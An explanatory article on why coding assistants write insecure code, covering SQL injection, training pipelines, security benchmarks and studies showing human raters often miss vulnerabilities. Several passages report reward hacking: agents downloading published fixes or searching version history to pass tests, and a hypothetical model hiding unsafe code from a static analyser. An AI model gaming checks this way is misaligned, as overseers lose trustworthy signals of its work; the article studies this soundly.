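# Training coding assistants to write secure code when raters cannot see the vulnerabilities

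## What makes code vulnerable, and how are coding assistants trained?

A coding assistant is a large language model, or a product built around one, that writes and edits computer programs in response to requests in ordinary language. The simplest assistants return a few lines for a programmer to paste in. Coding agents open a project's files, run commands, change the code and test the result with little supervision. Developers train these models partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements can reflect anything a reader notices, such as clarity or a missing feature. Many security flaws are hard to notice because the code reads well, runs, and does what the user requested. They cause problems only when someone gives the code input that its author did not anticipate.

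### One request, two answers

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. The database takes commands in SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. Here is answer A:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

And here is answer B:

```python
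def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

A pastes the name into the text of the SQL command. B puts a question mark where the name belongs and passes the name separately, as a parameter. Given the name `alice`, both functions return only Alice's row.

Now suppose the name comes from a form on a website, and a visitor types `alice' OR 'a'='a`. In A, the apostrophe after `alice` closes the quoted name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then looks for every row where the name is Alice or where 'a' equals 'a'. The second condition is always true, so A returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection, and the input is based on an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The same entry gives a more destructive string, which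 ends the first command and adds a second one that deletes every row. It works on database servers that accept several commands at once.

The crafted name does nothing to B. The programmer has fixed the structure of the command before any name arrives, so the database does not interpret the name as SQL. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, explains that a parameterised query searches for a user whose name matches the entire string, apostrophes included. No such user exists, so B returns an empty list.

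A also fails for some honest users. The apostrophe in a name like O'Reilly breaks the command in the same way, although it causes an error message instead of a leak. A programmer who tests the function only on `alice` and `bob` will see neither problem.

### How much code it takes to see a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not intend. The *CWE Glossary*, from the American non-profit MITRE, also requires that exploiting the flaw harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. It uses "weakness" for the underlying condition, which may or may not lead to a vulnerability in a given product.

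The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is MITRE's numbered catalogue of types of weakness. A's flaw, SQL injection, is CWE-89. MITRE's *New to CWE* makes clear that the numbers have no meaning of their own, but each entry includes a description, the usual consequences, possible fixes, sample code and cases from real products. A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one particular vulnerability in one particular product. CWE entries vary a good deal in breadth. CWE-89 is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the weakness, while CWE-862, missing authorization, is an abstract class with narrower entries beneath it. Counting flaws by CWE number therefore mixes broad categories with narrow ones. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and missing authorization fourth.

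A reviewer who knows the pattern can spot A's flaw in a single line, from the quotation marks and plus signs around `name`. Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), where a programmer writes a password directly into the source code, are about as easy to see. A is harmless if the rest of the program only passes it names from a fixed list, but a reviewer can reject A without checking whether it does, because B does the same job just as well.

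Other flaws cannot be confirmed by reading the function alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, call these vulnerabilities context-dependent. Their example is a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite that divides a quantity by the number of pieces a caller asks for. The program crashes if a caller asks for zero pieces, but this cannot happen if every caller rules out zero first. *Graph Is the Verifier*, a paper on vulnerability detection, has a subtler example.

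The function comes from PJSIP, an open-source library for internet calls, and does little more than read the next character of a message. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) traces the vulnerability to the calling code, which moves the reading position past the end of the buffer when a message is malformed. The buffer's limits are in a structure defined elsewhere, so the function looks harmless on its own.

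How much an attacker can get from vulnerable code also depends on configuration. OWASP advises developers to give each database account only the rights it needs. If A runs under an account that can read only one table, an attacker gets only that table, but an administrator's account would expose far more. The three lines of A don't show which account it uses.

Other flaws consist of a missing check, and B may have one even though it is safe from injection. The first example in MITRE's *CWE-862* is similar to B. It is a function that looks up an employee's record by name, with a parameterised query and a comment about avoiding SQL injection, but it doesn't check whether the person asking has permission to see the record. If a web page passes names straight to such a function, any visitor can read anyone's details. B has no faulty line for a reviewer to point to. It is secure if another part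 of the program checks permissions or if the table is a public directory, and insecure otherwise. MITRE notes that finding such flaws can require knowledge of an organisation's own rules, and that automatic analysis may miss them because the program produces no clear error.

### From public code to a finished assistant

Training runs in stages, though developers vary the details and sometimes return to an earlier stage.

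The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large amount of text and public code. Qwen (2026), in the technical report on its open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-Next, describes a code-heavy continuation of this stage with source code from GitHub in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens of it were whole repositories, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. A company can also start from someone else's model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant built on Kimi K2.5, an existing open-weight model, which Cursor first trained further on a mix dominated by code. In both cases, the model learns to predict well by imitating what programmers tend to write, whether that looks like A or like B.

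The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Qwen's developers included agent sessions they had verified by running the code, and answers to coding questions they had filtered for correctness and security. If every database example uses parameters, the model gets practice writing B, but it is never shown A as an example of what to avoid. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) identifies this lack of negative examples as a limit of the method.

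Preference training begins with a rater, a person who sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and an answer and produces a number, higher for answers that raters would probably choose. They use a reward model because people cannot judge every answer an assistant writes during training. The last step is the policy update, where "policy" means the model being trained. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common algorithms. PPO limits each adjustment to keep training stable, and GRPO scores several answers to the same request and compares them.

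Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. A rater who picks B over A therefore pushes the assistant toward using parameters in its code, while one who picks A, perhaps because its explanation was friendlier, pushes it away from them.

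A model can also take the rater's place. The Qwen team sampled several answers to each request and had a judging model compare every pair, using a checklist that included factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The team then fine-tuned on the ranked answers, with the stated aim of improving conversational quality and style.

Code has an advantage over most other writing because a computer can run it. In reinforcement learning scored by tests, the assistant attempts a task, a program tests the result, and the outcome is the reward. Masud and colleagues contrast such rewards, which come from fixed external checks, with learned scores, which can drift as the models that produce them change.

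*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses repository tasks with two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the assistant has finished the task. Pass-to-pass tests cover existing behaviour that should still work after the change. The reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass, so an assistant that passes eight of ten gets 0.8. If any pass-to-pass test fails, the reward is zero. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments with the same two sets of tests.

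Under a reward like this, A and B earn the same score if every test looks up an ordinary name. To distinguish them, someone has to decide to write a test with a crafted name. Qwen did include tasks that asked the model to write secure code or repair vulnerable code, aiming to cover both function and security.

Developers often combine several rewards. Cursor scores correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Developers then have to decide how much each reward should count, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Masud and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by adding a preference score only after the code has run successfully, so an answer whose code fails gets no credit for being pleasing.

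### Checks, measures and reward hacking

Training for security requires a security signal, which is any human or machine verdict on whether code is secure that developers use to train or correct a model. One source is the static analyser, which searches source code for known patterns of vulnerability without running the code. An analyser with a rule against building SQL commands from pieces of text would flag A but not B. Some analysers examine one function at a time, and others follow data through a whole program. Analysers have difficulty detecting missing checks. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness in detecting missing authorization, because the tools have trouble recognising custom permission schemes and may raise false alarms about functions that are open to everyone by design.

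Tests, by contrast, run the program. A functional test checks whether the program does what the user requested on ordinary input. For example, it puts Alice and Bob in the table, looks up `alice`, and checks that exactly one row comes back. A and B both pass. A security test runs the program on hostile input and checks whether the attack succeeds. For example, it looks up `alice' OR 'a'='a` and fails the function if any row comes back. A fails and B passes. To test B for missing authorization, a tester would have to log in as one user and request another user's record, which requires a running application with accounts and permissions.

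Neither functional tests nor security tests are enough by themselves. A function that always returns an empty list passes the security test but is useless. In a more realistic example from MITRE, stripping the apostrophe from O'Reilly may reduce the risk of injection, but the program then records the wrong name. Researchers therefore report the secure-and-working rate, which is the share of answers that pass both kinds of test. Several papers call it Func-Sec@1. If 80 of 100 answers pass the functional tests and 60 pass the security tests, but only 45 pass both, the rate is 45%.

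A model can also improve on the checks it was trained against without improving on anything else. A held-out test can detect this because it was not used to train the model or to produce its training signal. For example, if a model was trained on an analyser's warnings, its code could be tested with working attacks that were not used in training.

A held-out test can expose reward hacking, which means raising the score that a training signal gives without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Qwen describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in public projects but instead tried to download the published repair from GitHub, which would have satisfied the tests without any repair work. In a security version, an analyser might penalise A for pasting the name into the SQL command, and the model might learn to do the pasting in a helper function that the analyser does not follow.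 The warning would disappear, but the crafted name would still return the whole table.

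## How often do AI assistants write insecure code?

Published estimates of the share of answers that are insecure range from about 40% to about 90%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what researchers asked the assistants to write and how they judged the results, so the figures mean little without the methods. The earliest studies tested a much weaker product than today's, but later studies still use the same basic designs.

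### Early tests of Copilot

In 2021, GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. Pearce and colleagues tested it soon afterwards in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022). They wrote unfinished programs that stopped where the next lines could easily introduce one of 18 known types of weakness, and let Copilot continue. They judged about 40% of the results vulnerable, using a static analyser and their own inspection. They did not test whether the programs worked.

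Human programmers also write vulnerable code, so the 40% needs a human baseline. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) used a public dataset that links vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects to the changes that fixed them. For 153 of these vulnerabilities, they cut the file off just before the faulty lines, asked Copilot to continue, and kept its first code suggestion. They checked whether the suggestion matched the human author's flawed version or the later fix. Three graduate students reviewed the suggestions that matched neither exactly, without knowing which version was flawed, and a suggestion changed category if at least two agreed.

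Copilot reproduced the flaw in 51 of the 153 cases, wrote the fix in 39, and wrote something else in the other 63. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their design favours Copilot because every case is one where a human had already made the mistake. The humans' failure rate is therefore 100%, and any tool that sometimes writes something different will do better. A fair comparison would also include cases where the human wrote secure code. The researchers also looked only for the original flaw, so any of the other 102 suggestions could contain a different one, even those that matched the fix.

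The breakdown by type of flaw is more informative than the totals, although the numbers are small. For improper input validation (CWE-20), where a program fails to check what it receives, Copilot reproduced the flaw every time its answer matched either the flawed or the fixed code. In one case, the fix was a single added line, and Copilot left it out, as the human author had. For integer overflows and null pointers (references to data that does not exist), Copilot wrote the fix more often than the flaw.

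### Do people with an assistant write worse code?

Programmers can reject or repair what an assistant suggests, so the code they keep may be more secure than the suggestions. Two experiments measured the finished code, and their results seem to conflict.

Perry and colleagues at Stanford, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), gave participants security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text, signing a message and querying a database. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and others worked without one. Overall, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less, and put more work into rewording their requests, tended to write safer code.

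The other experiment is *Lost at C* (2023), which its lead author, Sandoval, summarises in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026). The researchers asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping list in C as a linked list, a structure in which each item points to the next. Half had an AI assistant. C programmers manage memory by hand, which gives them many chances to make serious mistakes. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was no more than 10% above the other group's.

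The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Secure encryption often depends on choosing the right library, algorithm and settings. An assistant can supply complete, plausible code that includes a poor choice, and a user who does not know cryptography has no reason to question it. The dangerous errors in a linked list are memory-handling mistakes, which students make with or without an assistant. Sandoval points out that a high rate of bugs in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that the result could be reversed for a web application, where injection and authentication flaws are more common.

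The results also conflict less than they appear to. A rate "no more than 10% above" the control group's is compatible with modest harm, and Sandoval warns that it does not mean the code was safe, since both groups wrote plenty of bugs. Both experiments used early assistants, and people now accept much larger pieces of code from agents, often with less reading. The Stanford result about confidence matters most for training because those participants had read the assistant's code and decided it was good enough to submit, which is close to what a rater does.

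### Veracode's four flaws

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has tested new models repeatedly since July 2025. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model receives a partly written program and has to complete a function described in a comment. A programmer could write the function securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the result.

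The 80 tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Weak cryptography means using an encryption or hashing algorithm that attackers can break. Cross-site scripting means putting untrusted text into a web page without neutralising it, so that one visitor can make code run in another visitor's browser. Log injection means writing untrusted text into a program's log file, where an attacker can forge an entry by including a line break.

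Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* announced the first round, in which models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases, so 55% passed. The average pass rate was still about 55% in spring 2026. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put it at 56% in July, although nearly all the code now compiled. Models specialised for coding passed no more often than general ones (51% against 52%). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, passed somewhat more often than others (56% against 51%).

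The first sizeable rise came on 29 October 2026, when Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although the 2026 announcement gave the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July. A one-point rise is about one task, since each task in a test of 80 is worth 1.25 points.

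The rates for each flaw explain why the average moves so little. The spring figures below are from Veracode, and the later ones are from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the October results.

| Share of answers without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
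| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

A model that always avoided the first two flaws and never avoided the last two would score 50%. In July, six of the eleven models on Veracode's leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on which four flaws Veracode chose. The same models would have looked much safer if Veracode had tested three easy flaws and one hard one.

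Veracode attributes the split to how much analysis it takes to avoid each vulnerability. A model can avoid SQL injection by copying a familiar pattern, the question mark in answer B. To avoid log injection, it has to identify which values came from a user and trace them to the log, sometimes through several functions. Vonk adds that cross-site scripting also has a standard fix, which modern web frameworks often apply by default, and that this may be why it is the only one of the four on which models have improved noticeably.

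Pass rates also vary widely between languages and models. Java had a pass rate of only 29% in the spring, compared with 57% to 62% for the other three languages. Veracode suspects that models have learned from a lot of old Java code. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* compares two successive OpenAI models that scored 68% and 70% overall. The newer one scored 85% in Python, up from 70%, and 60% on cross-site scripting, up from 50%, but did not improve in the other three languages. So a current model can do much better on cross-site scripting than the 18% average.

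Vonk found that the 18 models' October scores average 62%, but the four flaw rates average 50.4% and the four language rates 52.9%. These averages should agree if the October test still had equal numbers of tasks per flaw and per language. The spring figures have a similar gap, with the four flaw rates averaging 49% and the headline 55%. One guess is that the breakdowns include older models that the headline averages leave out. Vonk also notes that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from stronger models being added to the test. The evidence for a six-point improvement is therefore weak, though there is fairly good evidence that models have not improved at avoiding log injection.

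A much broader test by the security consultancy IOActive produced a similar average. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested 27 models and coding tools on 730 prompts each, covering 27 languages and 219 categories of vulnerability. The prompts did not mention security, and 72 automated detectors judged the answers. Average security performance was 59%. The worst results came from code that sets up servers and deployment systems, which Veracode's test does not cover. The rate of vulnerable answers for this code ranged from 70% to 97%.

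### When the code also has to work

A model can pass Veracode's test with a function that compiles but does the wrong thing. Two academic benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) count an answer as a success only if the code is secure and works correctly.

*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each backend had to pass functional tests and then withstand attacks that security experts had designed, covering 13 types of weakness. Even the leading models of the 11 tested rarely produced a backend that was both correct and secure.

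*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests coding agents in existing projects. The researchers started with more than 20,000 recorded vulnerability fixes in open-source software and kept those in Python projects where the maintainers had changed the tests along with the code. For each task, they went back to the version just before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature, and had an agent write a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent being tested then had to rebuild the feature.

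The project's existing tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the repair check whether the vulnerability is back. A task qualified only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. People then reviewed the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

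In one task, taken from Django, a widely used Python web framework, the agent has to write a function that checks a password against a stored one. If an account has no usable password, the safe version does a dummy calculation anyway, so every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could measure the response times and learn which usernames exist. A reader would be more likely to see the immediate return as an efficient shortcut than as a flaw.

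With SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its answers were both working and secure. The agents already had a general reminder to consider security, and more specific help did little. Telling the agent the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks. Having the agent predict the likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5%, but the share of working answers fell from 57% to 50%.

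Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, tests newer models on a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. In its *Is AI coding safe?*, the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.4% of tasks in March 2026, but code that was both working and secure for only 7.8%. A month later, Cursor with GPT-5.5 ranked first in the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with working code for 84.9% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 24.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken the lead on both measures, according to the company's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

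Some agents cheated by searching a project's version history for the published fix, so Endor Labs added checks to catch this. It also excludes some tasks from the score and uses them to detect models recalling a fix from their training data. Because of these two changes, its percentages are not strictly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. Cheating and recall would normally inflate a security score, so the low scores are more trustworthy than a sudden jump would be.

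*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports how four models performed when Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested them on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code. The four were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, whereas older models had managed only 44% to 61%. But only 24% to 36% of the new models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. In one of the tests, the model with the most working answers had the worst security score. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, funded the work and said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

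Kabanov also tested several ways to make the code more secure. A simple instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking for more reasoning did not improve security and halved the number of working answers. Having the model first write a threat model (a list of ways someone might attack the code) raised the secure-and-working rate to 43% to 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47% to 56% but required four to five times as much computation.

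In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan and then left it out of the code. Models could also often identify the correct measure when asked directly. Missing knowledge therefore can't fully explain the insecure code, and there is some room for training to improve how models apply the knowledge they have.

Veracode, Checkmarx, Endor Labs and IOActive have a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking, so it is worth checking how they select and present their results. But this interest does not explain the low scores, because BaxBench and SusVibes found models to be no safer than the vendors did. European Union and Swiss public money supported BaxBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Columbia and Johns Hopkins led SusVibes, with some funding from the company HydroX AI.

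### Why the percentages differ so much

GPT-5.5's results vary widely with the test method. The model scored 68% on Veracode's test in July 2026. When it ran inside Cursor on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes, 24% of its answers both worked and were secure, which is about 28% of the answers that worked.

All these studies chose tasks that give a model the opportunity to introduce a flaw, which a request to sort a list of dates rarely would. The rates therefore describe security-sensitive requests and can't be applied to all AI-written code. Veracode's infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) does something close to this when it applies the company's 44% failure rate to the half of all committed code that the company believes AI writes, although much of that code doesn't involve a database, a web page or a log.

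SusVibes is even more selective, because it includes only features that a human programmer implemented insecurely the first time. As in the Copilot comparison, those programmers would score zero on security. The benchmark shows that agents often write insecure code where people did too, but it can't show whether agents are worse than people.

Checking one flaw per task makes code look safer than it is. In Veracode's test, a function that avoids SQL injection passes even if it has no permission check. SusVibes tasks target 1.1 types of weakness on average, so a 175-line answer rated "secure" may have other flaws that the tests don't cover. Kabanov's range of 24% to 36% also covers only the flaw that each task was designed to expose.

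The method used to judge the code also matters. An analyser can flag code that nobody could attack and miss a weakness written in an unfamiliar way, while a security test covers only the behaviour its author thought to test. The Django timing leak, for example, needs a purpose-built test.

SusVibes also reports a lower rate because it divides by all tasks, including those where the agent never produced working code. Counting only working answers raises the figure for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet from 11.8% to about 21%. That is still far below Veracode's average, probably because SusVibes tasks involve many more types of weakness and require the agent to understand a large project.

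### Does a flaw in a snippet matter in a real product?

A flaw in a short piece of code may be harmless in the finished program, as answer A is if every name comes from a fixed list. Vonk gives a real example from the website where the blog post appears. The program behind its waiting-list form rejects any address that contains a space or a line break, so nobody could use an address to forge a log entry, even if a later function logged it without cleaning it. An analyser that saw only the later function might still report log injection.

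The objection is a good reason not to read Veracode's rates as counts of exploitable products. It applies particularly to log injection, where the danger depends on what the rest of the program does with the value and who reads the log. It is weaker against SusVibes, where the tests run the feature inside the full project and check for a vulnerability that the maintainers had thought worth fixing. The agents did worse on those tasks than on Veracode's snippets. Some of the flaws are still fairly mild. For example, learning which usernames exist is less serious than reading everyone's records.

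But the rest of the program can change, and someone may later connect a harmless function to a public web form. An assistant writing a single function often cannot know who will call it, and avoiding flaws like SQL injection takes almost no extra work. So training can reasonably treat the insecure version as a bad habit even where it does no immediate harm.

How often a model writes insecure code also affects what a rater could teach it. In October, Veracode found a pass rate of 12.6% for requests where log injection is possible. If a rater compares two independent answers to such a request, and each has a 12.6% chance of being safe, both will contain the flaw about 76% of the time and exactly one will contain it about 22% of the time. For SQL injection, with a pass rate of 83.7%, both answers will be safe about 70% of the time, and exactly one will be safe about 27% of the time. So even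 a rater who spotted every flaw could prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one in only about a quarter of these comparisons.

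## Can the people who rate code see the vulnerabilities?

A rater can reward the safer of two answers only after noticing that it is safer. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measures how often raters notice. It introduces CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs, and compares the choices of developers and language models. In 660 pairs only one program works, in 352 one is faster, and in 207 only one is secure. The other 145 pairs record which program developers would rather use.

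### 207 pairs, most of them "equally secure"

The security pairs began as vulnerable Python snippets from CyberSecEval, the benchmark that Kabanov also used. A static analyser had flagged each snippet. GPT-4o rewrote it to remove the flaw, and the researchers reran the analyser to confirm that the warning had gone. Some of the original requests specified the insecure method, such as a SHA-1 hash, so GPT-4o also reworded the requests to favour neither version.

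Eighteen software developers rated the code in pairs. About two-thirds had a degree in computer science, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Three of them judged each pair by majority vote, and they knew when they were judging security. Each developer took about nine minutes on a security pair and just under seven on a correctness pair. The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, where random choices would score 50%.

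The security score is close to what guessing would earn mainly because the developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each tie earned half a point. Ties account for about 37 of the 59.7 points. The other 22.8 points came from the 26.1% of pairs on which the developers made a choice, so they were right in roughly 87% of those (47 right and 7 wrong, with 153 ties). The same calculation for efficiency gives 78%, so their few security choices were more reliable than their efficiency choices. The majority rule also hides some individual successes, since two developers who saw no difference could outvote one who spotted the flaw.

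In one of the pairs they got wrong, both programs look up a running process by its ID. All three developers chose the vulnerable one, which builds a command as text and gives it to `os.popen`. That function passes the command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The secure program uses `subprocess.run`, which starts the lookup program directly and passes it the ID as plain data. If someone supplies `$(rm -rf *)` as the ID, the shell deletes files, while the secure version only searches for a process matching that text. Answers A and B differ in the same way, with a database in place of the shell.

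The developers rated their confidence "high" for 81% of their security verdicts and "very high" for the rest. A company that tried to clean its data by discarding verdicts from unsure raters would therefore have kept all of them. Participants in the Stanford experiment by Perry and colleagues were also overconfident about the security of their code.

The analyser that set the right answers could have been wrong about some pairs. If a flagged program was actually harmless, the developers were right to see no difference. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) finds that two popular analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, agreed with human labels in only 65% and 61% of cases respectively. As a rough check, if CodePrefBench's analyser was wrong about 39% of the pairs and the developers correctly called all of those equal, they would still have missed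 the difference in more than half of the pairs that had one. Using an analyser to choose the pairs probably also made the task easier, because it would have left out most missing permission checks.

The bigger limitation is that the developers knew they were judging security. Ordinary preference data usually comes from a broader question, such as which answer the rater would use. Liu and colleagues asked that question about 309 other pairs and kept only 145 after removing ties and conflicting choices, so developers often disagree about which program is better or have no preference even when they aren't asked about security.

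### How models judged the same pairs

Several 2024 language models scored highly on the 207 security pairs, including Mistral Large 2 (99.5%), Llama 3.1 405B (99.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (98.1%). Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, largely because it rated many pairs equal, as the developers had. The developers did better than the models on correctness, scoring 84.9% against 68.9% for the best model. Their notes suggest this was partly because they could test by hand whether a program worked, whereas judging security took specialist knowledge.

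The near-perfect scores do not mean that these models could find nearly every vulnerability. A model wrote the secure versions, an analyser approved them, and many of the flaws were standard examples of risky functions. A model trained on the usual advice about such functions will tend to give the expected answers.

Liu and colleagues also trained small preference models, using a method they call CodeFavor. Each model reads a request, two programs and a criterion, and chooses one of the programs. They trained the models on about 62,000 pairs in which one program was probably better, and produced these pairs in two ways. First, they took changes that programmers had made to public code and had a large model discard those without a clear benefit. The model rewrote each remaining change as a request, a worse program, a better program and a criterion stating what made it better. Second, they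 had a small model write programs and a larger one criticise and revise them, and treated each revision as the better program.

Two CodeFavor models chose the secure program less often when the criterion was left blank. The model based on Mistral Nemo chose it in 95.2% of pairs with a security criterion but in only 82.6% without a criterion, as its mistakes rose from 10 to 36. A smaller model based on Mistral 7B fell from 91.8% to 73.9%, as its mistakes rose from 17 to 54. A general criterion, not specific to security, worked almost as well as the security one, with the models scoring 92.3% and 91.8% respectively.

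Of these conditions, the blank criterion is closest to a rater who simply picks the better answer. Without the word "security", both models still chose the secure program most of the time, but they made about three times as many mistakes, even though they had shown they could judge most of the pairs correctly. Experiments with human reviewers have found a similar effect.

### Reviewers who do not know that security matters

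In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the project. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Eighty participants reviewed code that pasted an employee's ID into an SQL command, as answer A does with a name. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and those who had missed it could look again.

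In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues put two flaws into a 160-line user registration feature. The code hashed passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. If the database reported an error, the code also wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. Of the 150 participants, 33 received no special instructions, 41 were told to look for security problems, and the rest were told the same and given a checklist.

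| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found by reviewers who knew to look |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Weak password hashing (MD5) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The last column counts different things in the two experiments. For the first two flaws, it counts everyone who succeeded on either the first or second look. For the other two, it gives the results of a separate group that knew from the start.

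Much of the difference comes from what reviewers pay attention to. One participant who missed the logged password explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another, who missed the MD5 problem, assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. The only uninstructed reviewer to find the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake. A rater who is comparing two answers for clarity and usefulness has even less reason to think about attackers than these reviewers had.

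But attention does not explain everything. Participants recognised SQL injection because they had met it before, and one called it a textbook example. The unchecked quantity is less familiar, so reviewers have to work out the attack themselves. Even after the warning, 45 of the 66 people who had that version failed to find it. Eight of them mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check whether people were making an effort.

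Checklists did not help much either. One had only seven items, all relevant to the code, but the people who used it did not find significantly more flaws than those who had only the instruction. Asking raters to consider security takes little effort and is worth doing, but roughly half of them may still miss a flaw like the logged password.

Both experiments relied on online volunteers, and most people who opened the study pages never finished. Those who finished may have been more careful than the average rater. But raters, unlike these reviewers, see two answers side by side, which can reveal what one is missing, such as a check on a quantity. This doesn't help when both answers have the same flaw, as they often do with log injection, and the many ties in CodePrefBench suggest that seeing two versions is often not enough.

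### Reviewing code that an assistant wrote

In those experiments, researchers playing the part of a colleague supplied the code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers chose between adding a feature, starting a project and fixing a bug, and none of the tasks mentioned security. None of the developers mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, although the researchers had just interviewed them about it. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

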